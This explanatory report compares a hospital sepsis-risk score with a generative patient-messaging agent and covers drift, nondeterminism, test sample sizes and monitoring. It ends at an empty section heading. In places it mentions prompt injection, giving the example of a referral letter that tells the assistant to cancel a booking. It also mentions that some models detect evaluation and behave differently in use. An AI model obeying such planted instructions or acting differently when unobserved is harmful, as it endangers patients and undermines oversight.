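# Risk profiles of deployed AI systems: drift, novel inputs, prompt injection and the monitoring each requires

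## Predictive models, generative models and the ways they fail after deployment

An AI system is software built around a model that learned its behaviour from data. Even if developers test it before release, it can fail months later because the world has changed, someone has altered the system, it receives an input nobody foresaw, or an attacker has planted instructions in the text it processes. How likely each failure is, and how anyone would notice it, depends a good deal on the kind of model. Predictive models return a label, number or score, which is always the same for the same input. Generative models produce text, code, images or actions by sampling from a probability distribution.

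An imaginary hospital uses two AI systems. The first scores each patient's risk of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other chart entries, and it alerts staff if the score is above a threshold. The closest real counterpart is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems and now in its second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals used the model as of August 2025.

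The second system is an agent, a generative model that acts through tools. It answers patients' messages and can book appointments. Epic also sells one of these. According to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, a father who asks about his son's pink eye gets an answer and can also join the queue for a video visit. Reid Health (2026), a US hospital system, announced in May that it was the second in the country to launch the Emmie assistant. A more cautious design keeps a clinician between the model and the patient. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University, describes software that reads a patient's message and the relevant parts of the record, then suggests a reply. Clinicians there receive more than 5 million patient messages a year.

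### How each kind learns

In training, developers show a model many examples, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit the examples. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes this as an optimization problem of finding the weights that minimize the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. For the sepsis score, each example is a past hospital stay labeled "sepsis" or "no sepsis". Running the trained model on a new patient is called inference.

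Suppose the score used only two facts, whether the heart rate is high (x₁) and whether blood lactate is high (x₂), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A logistic regression, the method behind the first version of Epic's model, might learn this formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −4 + 1.5x₁ + 2x₂

The formula gives a risk of 1.8% for a patient with neither sign and 38% for a patient with both. Its three weights were estimated statistically from past patients, and a different set of patients would have yielded different weights. After training, the formula is fixed, so a patient with both signs always gets 38%. Epic's second version uses a large collection of decision trees instead, which are also fixed after training.

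The assistant's model is first trained in a different way. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) describes this training as self-supervision, in which developers blank out words in a text and train the model to fill them in, so the missing words serve as the labels. The resulting model has no particular task. Further training, called fine-tuning, adapts it to answer patients. At inference, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The draw is one reason the same question can get two different answers.

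The sepsis score is a kind of confidence score, since a higher number means a likelier case. Token probabilities are a poorer guide because they measure how likely the next word is, rather than whether the finished sentence is true. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) warns that most tools based on large models have no natural way to express uncertainty or to signal that a question lies outside their competence.

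### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People often call predictive systems deterministic and generative ones probabilistic, which causes confusion because "deterministic" can mean at least three things. On 2 March 2026 the Royal Statistical Society wrote that AI systems in general "produce probabilistic, not deterministic, results". *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, appeared two days later. It states that AI components consistently give the same output for the same input, as any software does. Both statements are defensible under different meanings of the word.

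In the strict sense, "deterministic" means repeatable: *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) defines an algorithm as deterministic if its inputs entirely determine its outputs. The sepsis formula meets this definition. The assistant, as its users meet it, does not, though the distinction is less sharp than it looks. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that a language model gave identical answers on repeated runs once the date in its hidden instructions was held fixed. It attributes the remaining variation to factors users rarely control, such as numerical precision and the model of graphics chip. Adelard's sentence is therefore right about the sepsis score but needs a proviso for the assistant.

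In a looser sense, "predictable" means *understandable*. An interview from the Royal Academy of Engineering contrasts deterministic systems, which have an "exact, predictable relationship" between input and output, with self-learning ones. The sepsis score fits neither category because it is both repeatable and learned. "Predictable" here has shifted from meaning that the system would give the same answer again to meaning that a person could work out the answer beforehand. A nurse could do that with two inputs, but nobody can do it in their head with the 66 features in Epic's second version. Adelard adds that an AI model's output is often a badly behaved function of its inputs, so good answers for two similar patients don't guarantee a good answer for a third who falls between them. The consultancy therefore finds it more practical to treat failures as random, even though each one is in principle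 systematic.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that perfect accuracy is hard for systems based on statistical learning, but that people expect AI in consumer products to "work deterministically", like software (quoted on Willison's blog, 2024). Those people presumably want correct answers, since getting the same wrong answer twice would not satisfy them.

A language model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and one case is enough to show this. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave three models a table of gene measurements and asked each one ten times for the top twenty genes in a borderline range. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini 3's list exactly matched the one from a standard statistical program, GPT-5.2's overlapped with it by 14% (shared genes as a fraction of all genes on either list), and Claude Opus 4.5's shared no genes with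 it. In another task, the Claude model named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. The study used a single dataset, and newer models have replaced all three.

Cowan, who leads AI innovation at the bank NatWest, compares three kinds of system. A tax calculator is repeatable, and its programmers can check it against written rules. A fraud model is just as repeatable when it runs, but the bank knows only from a sample how often it is right. A chatbot's output can vary between runs, and its accuracy is also uncertain. By this comparison, the sepsis score is like the fraud model. Because it is repeatable, an engineer can reproduce a bad alert and needs only one test per input, whereas the assistant needs several. But repeatability does not prevent errors, and any mistake the formula makes for one patient will recur for every patient with the same readings.

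### Where the two kinds differ in use

Wang and Barocas emphasize the task instead. A predictive model has a specific task, so its evaluators know what to measure and over which inputs. Generative models have no particular task, and evaluators who test a model's general abilities may learn little about how well it will do the job a hospital gives it.

| | Sepsis score | Patient assistant |
|---|---|---|
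| Range of inputs | A fixed list of chart entries | Any message in any wording, plus charts and attached documents |
| Range of outputs | A number from 0 to 100 | Any text, and actions such as a booking |
| Who can alter it | The vendor; the hospital, when it retrains the model or moves the threshold | The model's developer, the vendor, the hospital, and anyone who edits its prompt or reference documents |
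| Can anyone check an answer? | Usually, once the patient's outcome is known | Often only by expert judgement, since many replies have no single right version |
| Ability to act | None: staff decide what to do about an alert | Books and changes appointments itself |

Two rows of the table are less clear-cut than they look. Wang and Barocas describe predictive systems as tightly integrated, with developer and user often building them together. That doesn't fit a score that one vendor supplies to hundreds of hospitals, although Wong and colleagues report that all four health systems in their study first had the model tuned on their own past patients.

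The score is also hard to check, because the standard definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then count as evidence that the alert was right. Wong and colleagues raise this problem. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which is reassuring, but the count excludes patients whom nobody treated for infection.

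Monitoring the system in the last row means checking its actions as well as its final response. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, notes that an agent's final response can conceal needless steps, invalid tool requests, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. For example, the assistant might confirm the right appointment after opening the wrong patient's chart.

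### Counting alarms

When the sepsis score crosses its threshold for a patient who goes on to develop sepsis, that is a true alarm. When the patient doesn't, it is a false one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's second version silently, with no alerts to staff, over 31,951 hospital stays. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, their results look like this:

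| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (33 stays) | 20 true alarms | 13 missed cases |
| No sepsis (967 stays) | 120 false alarms | 847 correctly quiet |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that set off the alarm, here 20 of 33, or 62% before rounding. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that do not, here 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Even so, there are six false alarms for every true one, because sepsis is rare and 12% of the large group without it outnumbers 62% of the small group with it. The ratio also depends on what counts as one alarm. Tuttle and colleagues got these figures by judging each stay by its highest score. When they judged the scores hour by hour, they found 24 false alarms for every true one.

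*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. If only 5 do, the model overstates the risk fourfold. It may still rank patients well, since halving every risk it reports would change the numbers but not the order.

Tuttle and colleagues point out that Epic's score is not meant to be a probability, so a hospital has to learn from its own records what a given score means. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient who scored 30 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Across the four health systems they studied, with 227,091 patient encounters, specificity at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases ranged from 83% to 96%, and between 13%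 and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

### Failure after release, and why testing beforehand misses it

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, the sepsis score is applied to sicker patients than those in its training data, and its error rates can change even though its formula stays the same. Behaviour change occurs when the assistant starts to answer the same messages differently because someone has altered its model, prompt, settings, data or servers. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, notes that this can happen with no visible edit to the product's own code, for instance when the model's provider releases a new version.

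A novel input is one unlike anything in the system's training or tests, such as a child's chart entered into a score built for adults, or a message in a language the system was never trained or tested on. The Royal Statistical Society warns that performance on unusual inputs can degrade quickly and unpredictably. Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data, such as a line in an uploaded referral letter telling the assistant to cancel a booking. The sepsis score follows no written instructions, so it is not vulnerable to prompt injection, though someone could still falsify the readings it uses.

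All of these failures can occur without an error message. Naveed and colleagues note that a system can stay online and return valid-looking responses while its predictions get worse. A dashboard that tracks only uptime and speed will not show the decline.

This is why deployed systems need monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, "such as tracking, evaluation, data collection, or information gathering". The period after deployment begins once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a trial on one ward would count. The report covers the system and the components it directly interacts with, but not wider effects on society. Its definition is broad enough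 that a single audit would satisfy it. In the narrower, practical sense, a monitor repeats its measurement and has a rule for when to raise an alarm.

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release are not enough. Those tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and real users interact with a system in far more ways than testers try. Outputs can also vary under identical conditions. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Finally, a deployed system has many parts, from cloud servers to tools, that an attacker could target.

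Most of that list applies more to the assistant than to the sepsis score, and NIST wrote it mainly with generative systems in mind. But a gap between test conditions and real ones can make a predictive model fail even without randomness. A common measure of a sepsis model is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues report that when outside researchers tested the first version of Epic's model, their results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

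The need for monitoring is much clearer than how well it catches such failures. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluate it in live production.

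## Why a generative model answers the same question differently

Two patients who send the hospital's assistant the same question may get different replies, partly because the model draws each token at random and partly because of rounding error, which varies with how busy the servers are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) calls the random draw intentional non-determinism and the rounding error unintentional non-determinism. A developer can often turn off the random draw, but the rounding error is much harder to remove.

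### From scores to a token

To produce a token, the model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores.

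Suppose the assistant has written "You should" and only three tokens can come next: "ask" with a score of 2, "avoid" with 1 and "take" with 0. At temperature T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "ask" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| avoid | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
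| take | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability. The ranking of the tokens never changes. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

Replies can vary even at a low temperature, because each one contains many tokens. If the most likely token had a 99% chance of being picked at each of 100 steps, the software would pick it every time in only about 37% of replies.

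Some services offer a second setting, top-p, which drops unlikely tokens before the draw. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1, the software would keep "ask" and "avoid", whose probabilities add up to 91%, and never write "take".

A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability at T = 1. Here the values are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, with the same gaps as the scores. Adding the log probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the log probability of the whole reply. A developer can also use them to see how close the second most likely token was to the most likely one, which the text alone doesn't show.

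Not every service returns log probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes an option to get up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on the company's forum, a user who tested several models reported that some reject the request with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Chauvin and colleagues, who use log probabilities to detect unannounced changes to a model, found that 23% of the reachable model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

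### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

The same question often gets different answers even with the random draw turned off, although in theory they should be identical. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed (the starting number for the random draws) and ran the same tests 20 times on the same computing setup. Accuracy still varied from run to run, for example on a set of 100 college mathematics questions.

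The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1230, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact total is 1242. If it adds them one after another, each 4 is lost to rounding (1234 becomes 1230) and the total is 1230. If it adds the first pair and the second pair separately, it gets 1230 and 8, which add up to 1238 and round to 1240.

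Three digits is a realistic figure. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that models on commercial graphics chips commonly use a 16-bit format called BF16, which holds between two and three decimal digits, although chips usually keep more digits while computing a sum.

Something must also change the order of addition from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects for language models the popular explanation that a graphics chip's many cores finish at different times and their numbers are added in the order they finish. Language models' calculations normally avoid operations in which the finishing order matters, and when the lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, it got exactly the same result each time.

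The lab blames batch size instead. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a row of four numbers, a to d. When the row is alone in its batch, some of the chip's cores would be idle, so the chip splits the row between cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When there are four rows, each core can take whole rows, and it adds a, b, c and d in sequence. These are the same two orders that gave 1240 and 1230 above.

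The reply a patient gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The number and length of their messages affect the arithmetic, but the content doesn't. The server as a whole is strictly deterministic, since the same set of requests processed together gives the same outputs. But a single user can't see or control the other requests in the batch, so the system looks random to that user.

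Most of these rounding differences have no visible effect. If "ask" scores 2 and "avoid" scores 1, a change in the third decimal place leaves "ask" on top. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. Because the model reads its own earlier tokens before choosing the next one, that change can lead to others. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this with a small Llama model by processing 350 requests one at a time, then repeating them under normal traffic. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, after which the two versions soon had little in common.

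A predictive neural network that processes inputs in batches can also pick up rounding differences. But it returns only one number, so at worst a score that was almost exactly on the alarm threshold crosses it. The assistant is more vulnerable because it builds a long output from many small choices, each of which depends on the ones before.

### The Feynman experiment and the price of a fix

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model returned 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

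The lab then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, with "batch-invariant" versions, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions came out identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, because the lab changed only the order of the arithmetic. The lab tested only one prompt on one model, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result on a smaller model. Over 50 trials, the ordinary mode of the SGLang serving software produced as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while the new mode always produced one.

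The fix slows generation. In the lab's test, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after one improvement. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34%. Zhao and colleagues measured a much greater slowdown on larger models, which produced up to 74% less text per second. The tests used different models and hardware, so the figures don't form a trend.

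Gond and colleagues report that, in services with many users, one request that must be repeatable can also slow the others. Their server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole batch switched to the slower kernels and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

Most of the 2026 work tries to get the same guarantee more cheaply:

- Gond and colleagues let the server write at full speed, then recompute recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size. The server releases the tokens that match and rewrites from the first one that doesn't. More than half of requests needed no rewriting.
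- Zhao and colleagues process each incoming prompt alone and pad every later batch to one fixed size, so that the order of addition never changes. Their system handled between 15% and 324% more work than one with batch-invariant kernels.
- *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch and runs on standard kernels, but it doesn't guarantee equal results if the batch size changes.
- *Vosti* (2026) uses formal verification, a mathematical proof about the software made before it runs, to establish that each request's result is repeatable under stated assumptions.

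All this helps organisations that run their own servers. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the manual for a widely used serving program, still described the feature as beta in November 2026. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model depends on its provider, which offers less. OpenAI's page marks the seed setting as deprecated and says "determinism is not guaranteed". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort when a customer fixes the seed.

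Anthropic has removed the temperature control from its recent models. According to its *Migration guide*, any value other than the default has returned an error since Claude Opus 4.7, and a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic also tells developers to leave the setting out. Anyone testing an assistant built on one of these models has to plan for varying answers.

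### How many answers a test needs

Variation between runs makes it hard to tell whether a system has got worse. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, cites earlier findings that accuracy can vary by a few percentage points across repeated runs at fixed settings. The effect is largest for reasoning models, because they write out long intermediate steps and an early difference can grow along the way.

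Suppose 95% of the assistant's replies were acceptable before an update, and the hospital wants to know if the figure has fallen to 92%. It decides to accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (statisticians call this 80% power). The standard formula for the number of independent answers in each run is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

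where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.95 and 0.92, it gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 answers before the update and another 1,055 after it. With only 100 answers per run, the hospital would notice the fall about one time in seven. To tell 95% from 94%, it would need more than 8,000 per run.

Asking 100 questions about ten times each gives much less information than asking 1,055 different questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of error. *Prediction noise* arises because the model answers the same question differently. *Data noise* arises because the testers happened to choose these questions rather than others that were just as suitable. Repeating the questions averages out the prediction noise but does not reduce the data noise.

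If the assistant always gets the same 95 of the 100 questions right and the other five wrong, asking each question ten times yields 1,000 answers but no new information after the first round. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, stays at 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 different questions, it would be 0.7.

Most assistants are probably somewhere between that case and one where every question carries the same risk of failure. If ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions, then N questions asked K times each are worth

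N / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

independent answers. With ρ at one half, 100 questions asked ten times are worth about 182 answers, and no amount of repetition can take them past 200.

The sepsis score has negligible prediction noise but as much data noise as the assistant. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 95% from 92% would take about 1,055 patients with sepsis in each period, however repeatable the score is.

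Evaluators can validly reduce the number of answers they need by asking the old and new versions the same questions and comparing the results question by question. A hard question tends to be hard for both versions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. In some examples in *Measuring all the noises*, this makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Repeating the questions also helps more in this design, because prediction noise makes up more of the remaining noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired tests that accounts for the number of answers per question. The result still applies only to the kinds of question in the set.

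### When a test finds no failures

The hospital hopes to see no cases of a rare but serious failure, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. But seeing none in n trials doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

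| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the 3/n shortcut gives 30%) |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

At 5 million messages a year, roughly the volume at Washington University, a rate of 0.3% would mean 15,000 failures. By the same rule, the ten identical lists out of ten in Riasat's gene-list experiment are still compatible with a different list in about a quarter of runs. In the Feynman experiment, ten requests would have had a 92% chance of missing the "New York City" version.

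The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand clean answers to one message about chest pain put an upper bound on the likely failure rate for that message. They are little evidence of how the assistant will answer a patient who describes the same pain as heartburn, or who writes in Portuguese. Repeating a message is the right method when its exact wording matters, for example to find out how often the assistant mishandles a message that has already caused a complaint. The hospital needs a sample of its patients' messages to estimate how often the assistant fails across all of them.

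### What repeatability is good for

If an engineer can reproduce a bad reply exactly, they can change one thing at a time until it goes away. LMSYS recommends its slower mode mainly for this kind of debugging. Gond and colleagues add auditing, where an investigator may want to confirm that a given system produced a given reply. To make that possible, the hospital must have kept the full input (including hidden instructions such as the date), the settings and the software version.

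Repeatability also makes exact regression tests possible. Developers rerun a fixed set of test requests, called a regression set, after every change. If the old system always gave the same answers, a single different word is proof that something has changed, so developers don't need 1,055 answers to establish it. But an exact comparison can't show whether the change is for the worse, because it treats a dangerous instruction the same as a harmless rewording, such as "New York City" in place of "Queens, New York" when both are correct.

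Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format and the same division of work between chips. A provider that moves its model to newer chips could therefore fail a test that requires identical output, even though the model is unchanged.

Repeatable answers are not necessarily correct. Suppose the assistant has to choose between two single-token answers. If the correct one has a 60% probability, the assistant will be right every time at temperature 0. If the correct one has a 40% probability, the assistant will be wrong every time, whereas random sampling would be right 40% of the time. Sampling would also produce conflicting answers to the same question, a warning sign that is lost at temperature 0.

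## How predictive models lose accuracy as the world changes

Even with a fixed formula, the sepsis score's error rate depends on which patients arrive and what happens to them. Statisticians describe both with a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each combination of inputs x (the patient's chart) and correct answer y (whether the patient develops sepsis). Because a model's average error depends only on the model and P(x, y), if the error of an unchanged model rises by more than chance, P(x, y) must have changed. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* uses the term dataset shift for any such difference between training data and later data.

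### Input shift, label shift and concept shift

There are two ways to split the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how common each kind of chart is, and P(y|x) is the probability of sepsis for a patient with a given kind of chart. P(y) is the share of patients who develop sepsis, and P(x|y) is how common each kind of chart is among patients with sepsis and among those without it.

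In an input shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The new cancer ward mentioned earlier would cause one if a given set of readings still carried the same risk. If the score is right for 95% of surgical patients and 80% of cancer patients, and cancer patients go from 10% to 40% of the total, overall accuracy falls from 93.5% to 89%. The effect on accuracy depends on which patients become more common, and a shift towards those the model handles well would raise it. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that only some shifts degrade performance.

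In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For instance, better infection control makes sepsis rarer, but the patients who still get it look the same as before.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same patient chart now has a different correct label. A new definition can cause this suddenly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares three definitions that hospitals can compute from their records. One dates sepsis from a culture or antibiotics, and another from when a patient has organ dysfunction and at least two signs of inflammation. A hospital that switched between them would relabel some patients whose charts had not changed.

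Diseases and their treatment also change. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) tracked sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality from covid-related sepsis fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at 14.5%. By the end, a model trained on the first months would have predicted more than double the actual mortality for covid-related sepsis, unless its inputs captured the reasons for the fall. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* similarly warns about models trained before vaccination.

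The type of shift depends on the model's inputs as well as on what happened. If the chart records vaccination, part of the fall comes from an input shift, because more patients are vaccinated but the risk for each vaccinated patient is the same as before. If the chart omits vaccination, the same event is a concept shift.

Papers also define these terms differently. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses "label drift" for a change in the model's own predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for a change in the model's performance, whatever the cause.

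### What happens when sepsis becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest of the three to work out in numbers. Take a score with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 patients:

| | 10% develop sepsis | 2% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |

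With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p (the share of patients with the condition), the general formula is

share of alarms that are right = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so a team that tracks only those two figures will see nothing wrong. But nurses will notice that they now get six false alarms for every true one, up from about one.

The predicted risks are also wrong, because by Bayes' rule every patient's odds of sepsis shrink by the same factor. That factor is the new overall odds divided by the old, (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90), or about 0.18. If the two-input formula was well calibrated at 10% prevalence, a patient with both warning signs, whose predicted risk is 38%, now has a real risk of about 10%. A label shift therefore changes P(y|x) too, but because it scales everyone's odds equally, lowering the constant in the formula from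 −4 to −5.7 would correct every patient's risk without changing their ranking.

When a disease is less common, a smaller share of a test's positive results are correct, even if the test is very accurate. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a system that screens retinal photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes. For severe disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. Only 3.7% of patients had severe disease, and 50.7% of the system's positive results were correct, almost exactly the share calculated from these three figures.

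P(x|y) often changes in real populations, although this arithmetic assumes it stays constant. In the 2026 validation of Epic's second version by Wong and colleagues, 2.2% of patient encounters at MetroHealth in Cleveland met the criteria for sepsis, compared with 5.9% at the University of Michigan. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases at both, 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were right, against 13% of Michigan's, even though prevalence alone would have made MetroHealth's less reliable. The reason was specificity, which was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. It was probably lower at Michigan because that is a large referral hospital, where patients without sepsis are also very ill and harder to tell apart from those who have it. Specificity could fall in the same way at a single hospital if its patients became sicker over time.

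### Faults in the data feed

Sometimes the patients stay the same and only their recorded data changes. Suppose the software counts lactate as high above 2 millimoles per litre, and the laboratory starts to report it in milligrams per decilitre. A normal reading of 1 then arrives as about 9, and the software marks it as high. A patient with neither warning sign gets a risk of 12% instead of 1.8%. If the lactate feed fails altogether and the software treats a blank as "not high", the risk for the patient with both signs drops from 38% to 7.6%, probably below the alarm threshold.

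A faulty data feed can look like drift, since it changes both the mix of inputs and what each input means. But it needs a different remedy, because retraining on the faulty data would build the fault into the model, which would then fail again once someone repaired the feed. Naveed and colleagues, in their 2026 review, note that errors in data preparation can reach otherwise healthy models undetected. They also found that monitoring concentrates on the model's inputs and outputs at the moment of prediction, and that none of their sources covers the whole system.

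It is hard to predict which changes will harm a model's performance. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive one. The researchers detected no data shift from this change, even though the model uses laboratory results. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, D-dimer (for clots) and BNP (for heart failure). The researchers did detect shifts there, and performance fell in several groups of patients. After the D-dimer change, for example, the model's ability to rank patients with digestive diseases fell by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is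 perfect. Some of these groups were small, so the individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### When the model changes its own report card

A useful sepsis score can appear to get worse because the treatment it prompts changes the data people later use to judge it. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with 10% prevalence, the score raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones. If staff respond to every alarm and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80, the records will show 40 true alarms and 130 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct appears to fall from 47% to 24%. Sensitivity appears to fall from 80% to 67%, because the 20 cases the score missed are still in the records.

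Retraining on those records would make things worse, because the new model would learn that patients with these warning signs often turn out fine and would give them lower scores. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as "updating away useful signals" and calls for methods to separate real dataset shift from the effects of the model's success.

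Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. Lenders have a related problem because they can check a model only on the applicants they approved, and never learn whether those they turned down would have repaid. A silent trial, like the one Tuttle and colleagues ran, avoids the feedback from alerts by hiding the scores from clinicians, but it is hard to keep hiding them once patients are supposed to benefit from them.

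### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Covid-19 suddenly changed the conditions in which the first version of Epic's sepsis model operated. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each health system's first covid case, with at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

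Part of the rise occurred because hospitals cancelled planned surgery, which kept healthier patients away. If that had been the only change, and none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the daily count would have stayed at 953 and the share would have reached only 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients, covid itself or both.

The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so their figures can't show that the model failed. Many of those patients were gravely ill, and the extra alerts may have been right. But the researchers point out that hospitals had built their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit a patient with covid.

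### The 91% figure

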